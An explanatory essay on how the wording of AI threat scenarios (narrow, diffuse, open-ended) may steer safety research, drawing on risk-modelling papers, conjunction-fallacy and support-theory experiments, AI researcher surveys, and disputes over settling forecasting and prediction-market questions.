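# How the wording of AI threat scenarios steers which safety research gets done

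## What is a threat scenario, and what would count as crowding out?

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of it starts from a threat scenario, a written account of the harm, such as a beginner building a known pathogen with a chatbot's help or a criminal gang shutting down a hospital with malware that a model wrote. Researchers use threat scenarios to decide what to test, and AI companies use them in their safety frameworks, the published policies on which severe risks they test for and how they respond. One company quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) attaches at least one threat scenario to every catastrophic outcome on its list.

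Some harms are hard to describe as a threat scenario, because they build up from many small causes or because nobody has thought of them yet. A field that organises its research around clearly described threats may therefore neglect these harms. Some microbiologists said roughly this about US biodefence funding after 2001. Whether wording has this effect in AI safety is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer while "threat model" has several meanings and "crowding out" is a vague complaint.

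### Where "threat model" comes from

The vocabulary comes from computer security. In *Who Are "We"?*, Adam Shostack, a security engineer who ran the threat modelling process at Microsoft, separates two uses of the term "threat model". In the older use, it means what the defender assumes about the opponent, which can be stated in a few words, such as "a network attacker". Later, engineers began to use it for a structured account, with diagrams and tables, of everything that might go wrong with a product under development. Ed Amoroso had drawn "attack trees" of this kind by 1994, according to Shostack's *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling*, and in 1999 Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg wrote the paper that set out Microsoft's method. Shostack recalls in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* that people used the word "threat" both for the attacker and for the thing that might go wrong.

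AI safety researchers also use "threat model" in more than one sense. Some mean a person's overall picture of the ways AI could go wrong. Others use the term for each separate way, such as "AI that seeks power" or "AI that optimises a flawed measure", but disagree about how to separate them. Some hold that flawed measures lead to catastrophe only when the AI also seeks power, which would make one of these threat models part of the other. The choice of meaning matters in practice because a researcher with an overall picture can at least look for gaps in it. In security, the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* similarly warns against paying too much attention to adversaries, assets or techniques, and recommends several models of the same system because no single view is ideal.

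Here, a *threat model* is a piece of safety work's assumptions about who or what could cause the harm it is meant to prevent, and how. A *threat scenario* is a written account of how harm could come about, naming some or all of the actor, the means, the target and the size of the harm. One threat model can cover many scenarios. For example, "an attacker who can send the model any text" covers scenarios in which the attacker is a gang, a beginner or a teenager.

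The terms "threat scenario" and "threat modeling" both tend to suggest harms that have a culprit. NIST, the US standards agency, defines a threat scenario as a set of "discrete threat events" that belong to one or more threat sources and are "partially ordered in time", so a slow decline with no distinct events does not qualify. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids the phrase "threat modeling" because it implies a threat actor and some AI risks have no clear one. Usage is loosening, though. The W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide*, written for people who design web standards, also uses "threat" for dependencies between systems and harms to the web as a whole.

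A threat model also affects what kind of research makes sense. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares security work, which mostly assumes an attacker, with safety work, which has mostly dealt with accidents. Someone who studies accidents can collect data and estimate how often each fault occurs. Those rates are little use against an attacker, who may be able to reliably trigger a fault that would occur by chance only once in a million runs. Security researchers therefore look for the worst case, even when they are studying the same AI model as the accident researchers.

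### The parts of a scenario

A scenario can be thought of as a form with six slots: actor, means, target, size of harm, time span and the role of AI. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) fill in such a form for cyberattacks by combining actors, targets and "vectors" (types of attack). The actors come from a five-level scale that runs from hobbyist hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, and the targets come from government lists of critical infrastructure. There are 560 combinations, far too many to model, so the team favours scenarios with historical precedent and drops implausible ones, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence site, though it deliberately keeps a few novel elements. The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), also limits the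 selection to scenarios in which AI is expected to make a non-negligible difference.

Each slot can hold a lot of detail. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists six attributes for the actor alone, including technical sophistication, money and time horizon. Murray and colleagues measure the size of harm in dollars, while *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) uses a scale of six severity levels. AI's role may be to improve an attack, increase the number of attacks, or enable something that was impossible before.

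The slots are worth filling in because they can then be turned into numbers. Murray and colleagues multiply the number of actors by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. Suppose 20 gangs make five attempts a year each, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success costs the victim $2 million. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If access to a model raises the success rate to 15%, the expected damage rises to $30 million, and the extra $10 million is the *uplift*, the additional help that AI gives towards a harmful goal. A regulator can compare that number with a limit, and a critic can say which input is wrong.

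This is an advantage, but Murray and colleagues do not claim that the method works for "more diffuse risks" that cascade over time, such as disruption of the labour market. Detail also has drawbacks where the method does apply. Experts find a small step easier to estimate than a large one, but a model built from specific steps will leave out some of the paths that real attackers take, and two experts may picture different mechanisms for the same step.

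The way assessors choose scenarios can also favour familiar threats. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, assessors use comparable cases and "prominent threat models" to decide which pathways to analyse first. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it makes a threat that somebody has already described well more likely to be analysed early.

### One hazard in three wordings

Take a single hazard, an AI model that is very good at writing software and finding flaws in it. Here are three invented descriptions of what might happen:

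- **Narrow:** Within a year, a moderately skilled criminal gang uses the model to write ransomware, shuts down a regional hospital and causes losses above $10 million.
- **Diffuse:** Over a decade, thousands of firms fill their systems with AI-written code that few people read. Shared weaknesses spread, and hospitals, banks and power companies fail more often and recover more slowly.
- **Open-ended:** A model with these skills contributes to serious harm by a route that nobody has described.

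A researcher who starts from the hospital scenario can run an uplift study. She recruits people about as skilled as the gang, gives half of them the model, and asks everyone to attack a mock hospital network. After a few months she has an estimate of how much the model helps, which the company can use to decide on safeguards.

She can't run such an experiment on the decade of unread code. She might instead sample code from the same firms every year, or trace which services depend on the same components. Chin matches types of risk with suitable measures. For harms that arise among many parties, he lists mapping their interactions. For harms without a linear chain of causes, he lists systems-theoretic process analysis, an engineering technique for finding dangerous interactions among parts that may each work as intended. These studies take years, and a sceptic can always attribute the results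 to something other than AI.

When a threat scenario has open-ended wording, a researcher has to explore. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, includes "open-ended testing to discover unexpected behaviors" in a template for safety frameworks. Incident reports would also help. It is hard to know when to stop, because finding nothing may only mean that she looked in the wrong places.

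The three wordings correspond to terms that are easily confused. A *narrow scenario* names a particular actor, weapon, weakness or event. A *diffuse failure* is harm that builds up from many causes or actors, with no single event or culprit. An *unknown failure* is a route to harm that nobody has yet described. A diffuse failure can be well described, because "diffuse" refers to how the harm happens and not to how much people know about it. Chin describes one such failure, gradual loss of control, with a pathway that runs from AI that can do most work, through the loss of jobs, to people who cannot afford basic needs. He classes it as unintentional, non-linear and the product of many agents, whereas an attack with a biological weapon is intentional, linear and the work of a single agent. Nobody can draw a pathway for an unknown failure without making it known, so an open-ended wording can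 at most give people time and permission to look for one.

### Steering and crowding out

*Steering* is a change in what researchers work on caused by how a threat is worded. Shostack gives a small example from Microsoft, whose development rules required threat models of "all new features and the product as a whole". Shostack says many models grew from the bottom up partly because each team owned a feature and tended to model its own part, and partly because of how the rule was phrased. Wording can also determine who gets funded. Qi and colleagues report that the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing those systems against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded defences against adversarial attacks under a different heading. The exclusion alone does not show that any researcher changed topic.

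*Crowding out* is steering that leaves less work on other threats than there would otherwise have been. Much steering doesn't have this effect. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, 25 of whom study diffuse failures, and funders open 30 posts on a named threat.

| Who fills the 30 posts | Size of field | People on diffuse failures | Share of field | Displacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 100 | 25 | 25% | – |
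| 30 newcomers who would otherwise have stayed out | 130 | 25 | 19% | 0 |
| 20 such newcomers, 10 people from diffuse work | 120 | 15 | 12.5% | 0.33 |
| 30 newcomers, 5 of whom would have joined diffuse work | 130 | 25 | 19% | 0.17 |

The *displacement ratio* is the work lost elsewhere divided by the work gained on the named threat:

> displacement ratio = (other work expected without the posts − other work observed) ÷ work gained on the named threat

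If research on the named threat gains 30 people and other work loses ten, the ratio is 10/30. A ratio of one would mean that other work lost one person for each person gained on the named threat. A negative ratio would mean that other work grew more than expected.

When newcomers fill every post, the share of diffuse work drops from 25% to 19% although nobody has left it. This is not crowding out. The last row of the table has the same head counts and the same share, but it does show crowding out, because five people who would have studied diffuse failures are studying something else. Checking head counts can keep a critic from mistaking a falling share for crowding out, but only a comparison with what would have happened otherwise can tell those two rows apart.

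### What evidence could show it

COVID-19 offers a test case for crowding out because it arrived without warning and quickly drew in medical researchers. In *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on publication dynamics*, Raynaud, Goutaudier and colleagues (2021) projected the earlier publication trend of nine leading journals to the end of 2020. The trend implied 1,632 studies on other subjects between February and December, but the journals published 1,344. Dividing the shortfall of 288 by the 1,022 COVID-19 studies gives a displacement ratio of about 0.28. The ratio for these nine journals alone is somewhat higher, because the 1,022 include papers from a tenth journal.

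The tenth journal more than doubled its weekly output of non-COVID studies in 2020, and Raynaud and colleagues left it out of the projection because such an unusual pattern would bias the result. Including it turns the fall in non-COVID studies into a rise. Their own totals imply that the ten journals together published 2,367 non-COVID studies in 2019 and 2,930 in 2020, an increase of nearly a quarter, even though non-COVID work shrank to 74% of the total.

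*The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2022) analyzed a far larger sample, 3.6 million papers under some 28,000 medical subject headings. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group, after checking that the two had moved in parallel beforehand. Output under the headings closest to COVID-19 rose about 6.5-fold relative to unrelated headings. Under those closest headings, the number of papers citing pre-pandemic grants roughly tripled, which suggests that researchers had redirected existing money. Output under unrelated headings fell by 10 to 12%.

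That last figure is the one that matters for crowding out, but it is the weakest. The unrelated headings were the comparison group, so their own decline can only be compared with their 2019 level, and laboratory closures could also have caused a drop. *Collateral damage* compared publication rates across keywords and found that they fell about as much outside medicine as within it, even though COVID-19 research had far more people to attract within medicine.

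In ordinary times, researchers change topics less readily. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the US National Institutes of Health and found that shifting a scientist's topic even slightly takes substantial funding. If the same holds in AI safety, most jobs on a named threat will go to newcomers, and any research crowded out will be what those newcomers would otherwise have done. It may not hold, because AI safety researchers seldom have to build a new laboratory to change topics.

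Showing that wording steers researchers also requires separating its effect from that of the danger itself, which the pandemic studies did not have to do. Researchers turned to COVID-19 because people were dying of it, whatever anyone called it. A test of wording would need to compare two descriptions of the same danger. A funder could send narrow and open-ended versions of the same call for proposals to comparable groups of applicants, or an analyst could look for a rule whose wording changed on a known date while the danger stayed much the same.

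Head counts can also overstate the damage, because work on a named threat sometimes helps with others, an effect called *spillover*. Qi and colleagues cite a finding from image recognition that a defence attackers had learned to bypass still made a system substantially more robust to everyday distortions in its pictures. In the ransomware case, a team that repairs software shared by many hospitals also helps limit the slow spread of common weaknesses, while a team that writes test questions about ransomware probably does not. If a fifth of the effort on the named threat is useful against diffuse failures, the 30 people in those posts contribute as much as six researchers working on those failures full-time, and the loss of ten in the table shrinks to four. If a third of the effort is useful, they contribute as much as ten, and there is no loss.

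## Does a detailed scenario seem more likely than a vague one?

Each detail added to a threat scenario makes it less likely to come true. A criminal gang shutting down a regional hospital with ransomware that a model wrote is only one of many ways people could use AI to cause serious harm, so it can't be more probable than someone using AI to cause serious harm in any way. Psychologists call this the conjunction rule and write it as P(A and B) ≤ P(B). People often judge the detailed scenario more likely anyway, especially when the extra detail makes a better story. If funders and researchers do the same with AI risks, they may give narrow scenarios more attention than the evidence warrants.

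### Outcomes with a cause attached

The classic experiments are in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In July 1982, the two psychologists questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The average answer (a geometric mean, which keeps a few high answers from dominating) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion.

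Mentioning the invasion more than tripled the estimate. The effect was smaller in a question about oil, where forecasters gave a 30% fall in US consumption a probability of 0.22%, and the same fall together with a dramatic rise in prices 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that people who imagine such a large fall already assume high prices, so mentioning them adds little.

A detail seems to add most to a scenario's perceived likelihood when it supplies a plausible cause that people would not have thought of themselves, but even an obvious link has some effect. In another of the experiments, 115 students were asked whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. 58% wrongly chose the second. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, only 29% made the same mistake, so much of the error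 came from the link between age and heart attacks. Threat scenarios contain many such links, since the motive, the method and the weak spot all help to explain the harm.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main tool for judging probability. One reason was that scenarios make an outcome that needs a sequence of likely steps seem more likely than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways. Suppose an attack needs seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of success. The chance that all seven succeed is 48% (0.9⁷). If a hospital depends on seven independent suppliers, each with a 10% chance of failing badly within a decade, the chance that at least one fails is 52%. Many people will still find the attack more likely, because each step will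 probably work and each supplier will probably be fine. Diffuse failures tend to be like the supplier example, with many unlikely ways to happen.

The essay *Burdensome Details* later applied this lesson to speculation about future technology. It advises asking where every detail in a prediction came from.

### Causes missing from a list

People can also misjudge a threat because a list leaves it out. In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they published in 1978 about a car that wouldn't start. It used a fault tree, a diagram that breaks a failure down into its possible causes. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students divided 100 failures among the branches, and other students did the same with a tree that lacked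 three of the named branches. Both groups were warned in the instructions that the named causes probably did not cover everything.

Anyone who allowed for the missing branches would have moved those branches' share to "all other problems". Few people moved enough, and professional mechanics also moved too little.

| Who saw the shortened tree | People | Share for "all other problems" on the full tree | Share it should have had on the shortened tree | Share they gave it |
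|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 29 | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students; no battery, fuel or engine branch | 26 | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics; no starting, ignition or mischief branch | 16 | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

In the first row, the students moved only about a sixth of the missing share (6.2 of 39 points) and gave the rest to the causes they could see. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, moved about two-fifths. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as the students, which seems a little harsh, although a comparison between such small groups is rough. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. An incomplete list of AI threats might likewise make the total risk look smaller.

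The same chapter has more direct evidence about diffuse harm. When students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many Americans died of various causes, they thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, which in fact killed about 15 times as many. They tended to overestimate deaths from dramatic causes and underestimate deaths from causes that kill one person at a time and are common in non-fatal form. Newspaper coverage had similar biases, though Slovic and colleagues note that the coverage could influence people's judgments or be influenced by them.

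### Support theory

*Support Theory* (1994), by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, offers one explanation for why the wording of a list matters. The idea is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and not to the events themselves. For two rival descriptions, A and B:

> judged P(A rather than B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the *support* for A, meaning the strength of the evidence that the description calls up. To *unpack* a description is to replace it with a list of its parts, as when "death from homicide" becomes "death from homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". The list can remind people of cases they had forgotten and make the others more vivid, so according to the theory it has at least as much support as the original:

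> s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ)

In an invented example, a panel estimates how AI is most likely to cause its first major disaster. The options are misuse (with a support of 4), loss of control (3) and a catch-all category, "anything else" (3). The catch-all category gets 3 ÷ (3 + 7), or 30%. The organiser then replaces "misuse" with three named cases: a ransomware attack on a hospital (3), a beginner who builds a known pathogen (2) and a fake video that starts a riot (2). Misuse as a whole now has a support of 7, so the catch-all category falls to 3 ÷ (3 + 10), or 23%, although nobody has learned anything about what might be in it. If the organiser had unpacked "anything else" instead, and its parts had a total support of 6, its share would have risen to 6 ÷ (6 + 7), or 46%.

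Doctors behave much like this panel. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them divided 100% between two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half had three more diagnoses on their list. Those three and "none of the above" together covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list, but they received 69%. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the shorter list and 16% with the longer one.

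In Tel Aviv, Redelmeier and colleagues described a man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%. When medical students considered only two outcomes, surviving the hospital stay or dying during it, the averages added up to 99%. This fits the theory's prediction that the estimated probabilities of two complementary descriptions always add up to 100%.

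### Objections and failed predictions

Some critics think the conjunction effect is partly a misunderstanding about language. In the best-known version, people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cared about social justice as a student, and most rank "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". They may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, or "probable" to mean something like "believable".

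Tversky and Kahneman answered this objection with a hypothetical bet, worded without "probable" or "and", on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Their 59 subjects could bet on the sequence red-green-red-red-red or on the same sequence followed by a green. 63% preferred the longer one, even though it can't appear without the shorter one. The objection is also weak against the Istanbul result, because each forecaster saw only one description and had no reason to read "suspension of relations" as "suspension without an invasion".

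A better defence of the forecasters is that the second group had a hint. Reading about Poland may have alerted them to a route that the first group had overlooked, which would be a good reason to raise their estimate. In that case the first group made the mistake, and the detailed scenario improved the forecast. Neither event happened in 1983, but this does not settle the matter, since everyone had thought both improbable. Narrow AI scenarios may likewise correct people's estimates of risks they had underrated, but they would not do this for routes that nobody has written down.

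The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued that the laws of probability do not clearly apply to single events, and that people reason much better about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves found that frequencies help. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When the questions asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% did. *Support Theory* also reports a weaker effect for frequencies than for probabilities. Asking for frequencies suits ransomware, where analysts have many attacks to count, better than a catastrophe that has never happened.

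Unpacking does not always raise probability estimates. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski tested it on 162 British and American students in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* (2001). One item described Sarah, an eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals, and asked how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Across all the items, mentioning a typical case, such as "tarantulas or some other types of pets", barely changed the average estimate (57.3%, against 56.2% without one). Mentioning an untypical case, such as horses, lowered it to 44.6%, contrary to support theory. The researchers suggest that people sometimes average the support for the cases instead of adding it up. In the invented panel, far-fetched examples might then cut the support for misuse from 4 to 3, which would raise the catch-all category from 30% to 33%.

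Some evidence also conflicts with the rule that probability estimates for two complementary descriptions add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found pairs of estimates that added up to more than 100% and others that added up to less. In the case of fault trees, Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, confirm that people move too little probability to "all other", but they consider explanations besides a failure to think of the missing causes. The categories may be ambiguous, or people may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Such trust can be reasonable, but it would still lead a reader of an AI company's list of threats to neglect whatever the company had left out.

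Detail sometimes makes a scenario seem more likely, especially when the detail is typical of the threat or supplies a convincing cause. Risk modellers tend to select scenarios of this kind. Murray and colleagues, for example, favour cases with historical precedent.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The closest evidence about AI comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The survey randomly assigned different wordings of some questions, including three about the chance of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

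| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second question covers one route to extinction and the first covers every route through AI, so the second answer should not be higher. But the median answer to the second question was twice as high, as in the 2022 survey. The gap between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This looks like a mild case of the conjunction effect among people who know the subject. Some respondents may instead have estimated how likely extinction would be if humans had already lost control. Tversky and Kahneman thought a similar confusion made conjunctions that include a cause especially prone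 to error.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, stresses that the answers agree. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she points out that the median was at least 5% for every version of the question, even among researchers who had given the subject little thought. A factor of two is modest, and differences between surveys can be as large. For "extremely bad" outcomes, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median of 5% from a 2016 survey, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports 2% from a 2019 survey.

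Wording had a far larger effect on timelines. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap is hard to justify, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The occupation group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about concrete examples may have made full automation seem further away, which would be the opposite of what happened in Istanbul. The two questions also differed in other ways. For example, only the task group had instructions to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

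The form of the question also affects forecasts. Researchers who gave a year for each of several probabilities put the 50% point for tasks 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each of several years put it 34 years away. The form of the question can also distort trends. *Forecasting AI Progress* followed 49 researchers who had answered in both 2016 and 2019. Their forecasts changed by a statistically significant amount under one form of the question but not under the other.

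The general public may be even more sensitive to how a question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a separate test from 2023, in which the institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some other events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' quantitative training might protect them from an effect of this size. The test varied the answer scale and the example odds, but not the description of the threat.

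Work from 2025 and 2026 has added more warnings than experiments. The 2025 critique mainly targeted a question in which experts estimated what share of their panel would later say that a given scenario of AI progress best matched reality. The institute had reported these estimates as the probabilities of the scenarios, but it changed the wording of its report, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing effects among the limitations of expert surveys. No published survey seems to have compared AI researchers' estimates for a narrow and an open-ended account of the same disaster.

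One 2023 survey suggests that researchers take diffuse harms seriously when somebody names them. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. Of those who responded, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, 71% for worsening economic inequality, and 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses.

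### From judging a threat to working on it

Almost all of these studies measure only what people believe, so they cannot show that wording steers decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues did test a decision. They described a woman with a fever and a headache to 148 medical students and asked whether they would order a brain scan. Of those who read that her condition could be one of many, "including sinusitis", 20% said yes. When the sentence also named four more serious conditions, 32% did. Wording can therefore change a decision, at least one that is quick and has no consequences for the person making it.

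Grace and colleagues found no such difference when they varied the wording of a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research. Some respondents saw a definition with four examples of such research, and others saw a fifth example, about reducing bias in AI models. The two groups gave nearly identical answers, but they were rating the field as a whole, so the extra example could still have changed which parts of it they favoured.

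People also don't always want to work on a problem they think is important. The same survey presented the alignment problem as an argument that advanced AI will do what people ask for and not what they want, and 54% of respondents called it very important or one of the most important problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems, and 57% thought it was harder.

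The difficulty of studying a problem could also steer researchers, even if they make no error of judgement. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research, and calculated each area's promise by multiplying its importance by its tractability. Suppose a diffuse failure scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, while a narrow threat scores 3 and 4. The narrow threat has the higher product, 12 to 10, although it is rated less important. A scenario that makes a problem easier to study could therefore raise the problem's score without making it seem more likely. The ratings record which areas specialists consider promising, so a test of whether scenarios steer research would also have to track what the specialists went on to study.

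## What is lost when a threat becomes a forecasting question?

The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues could estimate the chance of "permanent and severe disempowerment" without agreeing on what would count as disempowerment, since nobody will ever score their answers. Forecasting platforms score their users' predictions, so each question needs *resolution criteria*, the written rules for deciding how it turned out. These rules make a forecast checkable, but they can leave out much of what people were worried about.

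Metaculus, a website that scores its users' forecasts, says in its guidance that "When will the United States collapse?" is too ambiguous, and suggests asking instead for the country's score in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. Anyone can look up that score, but it measures political rights and civil liberties, so it might stay high while the economy collapsed, or drop without anything most people would call a collapse.

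### Who settles a question

Any registered user of Metaculus can propose a question. Moderators choose the best proposals and help edit them, but only administrators can settle a question. A yes-or-no question can end as Yes, No, Ambiguous or Annulled. Metaculus uses "Ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "Annulled" when the facts are clear but the question's rules don't fit them. Nobody gets a score in either case. Administrators sometimes clarify the rules of an open question, but they try not to change its meaning, because doing so would be unfair to people who have already forecast.

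Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A price of 18 cents implies a probability of about 18%. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* explains that Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, settles its own contracts using sources named in the terms it files with the regulator. Polymarket uses an outside system called UMA to settle its contracts. Somebody puts down a deposit and proposes an answer, which stands if nobody challenges it in time. If the challenges continue, the holders of UMA's digital token vote. The vote takes two to four days, and voters who back the losing answer forfeit some of their tokens, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026).

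The Defiant (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal investigation that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly a fifth of disputes, at least one voter had bet on the result.

### How questions go wrong

Some questions are ambiguous because reasonable people understand a word differently. In 2025, Polymarket traders bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He then went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes how traders disputed both possible answers before token holders settled on No.

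Two platforms can also settle the same event differently. At the 2026 Super Bowl, the rapper Cardi B danced on stage, but it was unclear whether she sang. Fortune (2026) reported that Kalshi decided it couldn't tell whether this was a "performance" and settled at the last traded price, 26 cents for Yes. Polymarket ruled that she had performed, according to Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026).

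Other questions have rules that don't cover every outcome. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes that Polymarket's market on the 2024 world blitz chess championship could pay out on only one winner, but the organisers declared two. Questions about AI often have similar gaps. For example, a question about when a model will reach a certain test score may not specify whether the model can search the web, or make many attempts and submit its most common answer.

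A question's rules can also be clear and complete but fail to match what people want to know. One Kalshi contract asked whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would leave office before 1 March 2026. US and Israeli strikes killed him just before the deadline, but under the contract's terms his death did not count as a Yes. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* reports that Kalshi's chief executive said this clause had always been in the published rules, and that the company reimbursed traders' net losses. Traders still sued, alleging that Kalshi had not properly disclosed the clause (Perera, 2026, *Kalshi Is Sued Over 'Death Carveout' For Khamenei Trades*). Such clauses can be sensible, since a market that pays out on a death gives people a reason to want one, but this clause excluded an obvious way for an 85-year-old to leave office.

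Questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the mental work people can, tend to become worse measures of AGI as they age. In a well-known Metaculus question from 2020, forecasters predicted when someone would announce the first "weakly general" AI. A single system had to pass a Turing test like the one in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that has since ended. It also had to solve puzzles about pronouns, do well on a school mathematics exam, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play.

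The question's criteria, which include playing an old Atari game, were reasonable signs of generality in 2020. AI companies now have little reason to teach their best models the game, so the date when the criteria are met depends partly on whether anyone chooses to do so. New criteria could bring the question closer to what people now mean by AGI. But they would be unfair to people who had forecast under the old ones, and a change in the average forecast could then reflect the new criteria as much as any news about AI.

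### The student debt question

In early 2022, many Democrats were urging President Biden to cancel student debt. That February, Kalshi (2022) filed the terms of a contract called "Will student debt be forgiven?" The contract was meant to cover only broad forgiveness, and its terms define "broad-based" carefully. The maximum benefit had to be at least $5,000, and the scheme had to be open to all federal borrowers, apart from a dozen permitted restrictions such as an income limit. The terms also give examples of what would and would not count, and cite specific bills in Congress.

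A less conspicuous clause limited the contract to new laws and executive orders. On 24 August, Biden announced that he would cancel up to $10,000 for most borrowers below an income limit, and more for some. The plan looked broad-based, but it relied on the Department of Education rather than a new law or executive order. Kalshi emailed its traders that forgiveness by other means, such as a presidential memo or a department rule, would not count. In that case the market would stay open until January 2023 and resolve to No. The company apologised for the confusion and said it was taking steps to prevent similar problems.

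Other question writers had made the same assumption. David Epstein's question about student debt on Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, was also limited to an executive order or legislation. People on both sites had thought hard about who would benefit but had not allowed for a different legal route. The Supreme Court struck down Biden's plan in 2023, so No was closer to the eventual outcome than many traders had expected, but the clause was not written with that in mind.

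An older contract on a North Korean missile test resolved to No even though the test took place, because the US Department of Defense, which had to confirm it, declined to do so. A question about an AI-assisted biological attack could fail in the same way if it required a government to confirm that the attackers had used AI, even if its writer had carefully specified the pathogen, the number of victims and the deadline.

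### How often settlement fails

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) has the best figures on annulment. The researchers built a system of AI agents that write forecasting questions, starting from news articles and company forecasts. An expert forecaster checked 100 of its 1,499 questions and found that three needed annulment, one of them because a US government shutdown had interrupted the data. The researchers estimate an annulment rate of 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus.

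The interval just includes the Metaculus rate, so the system may not be better. It also had an easier task, because all of its questions had to resolve within about three months. Metaculus warns that good questions are harder to write about more distant events, and many AI threats lie years or decades ahead.

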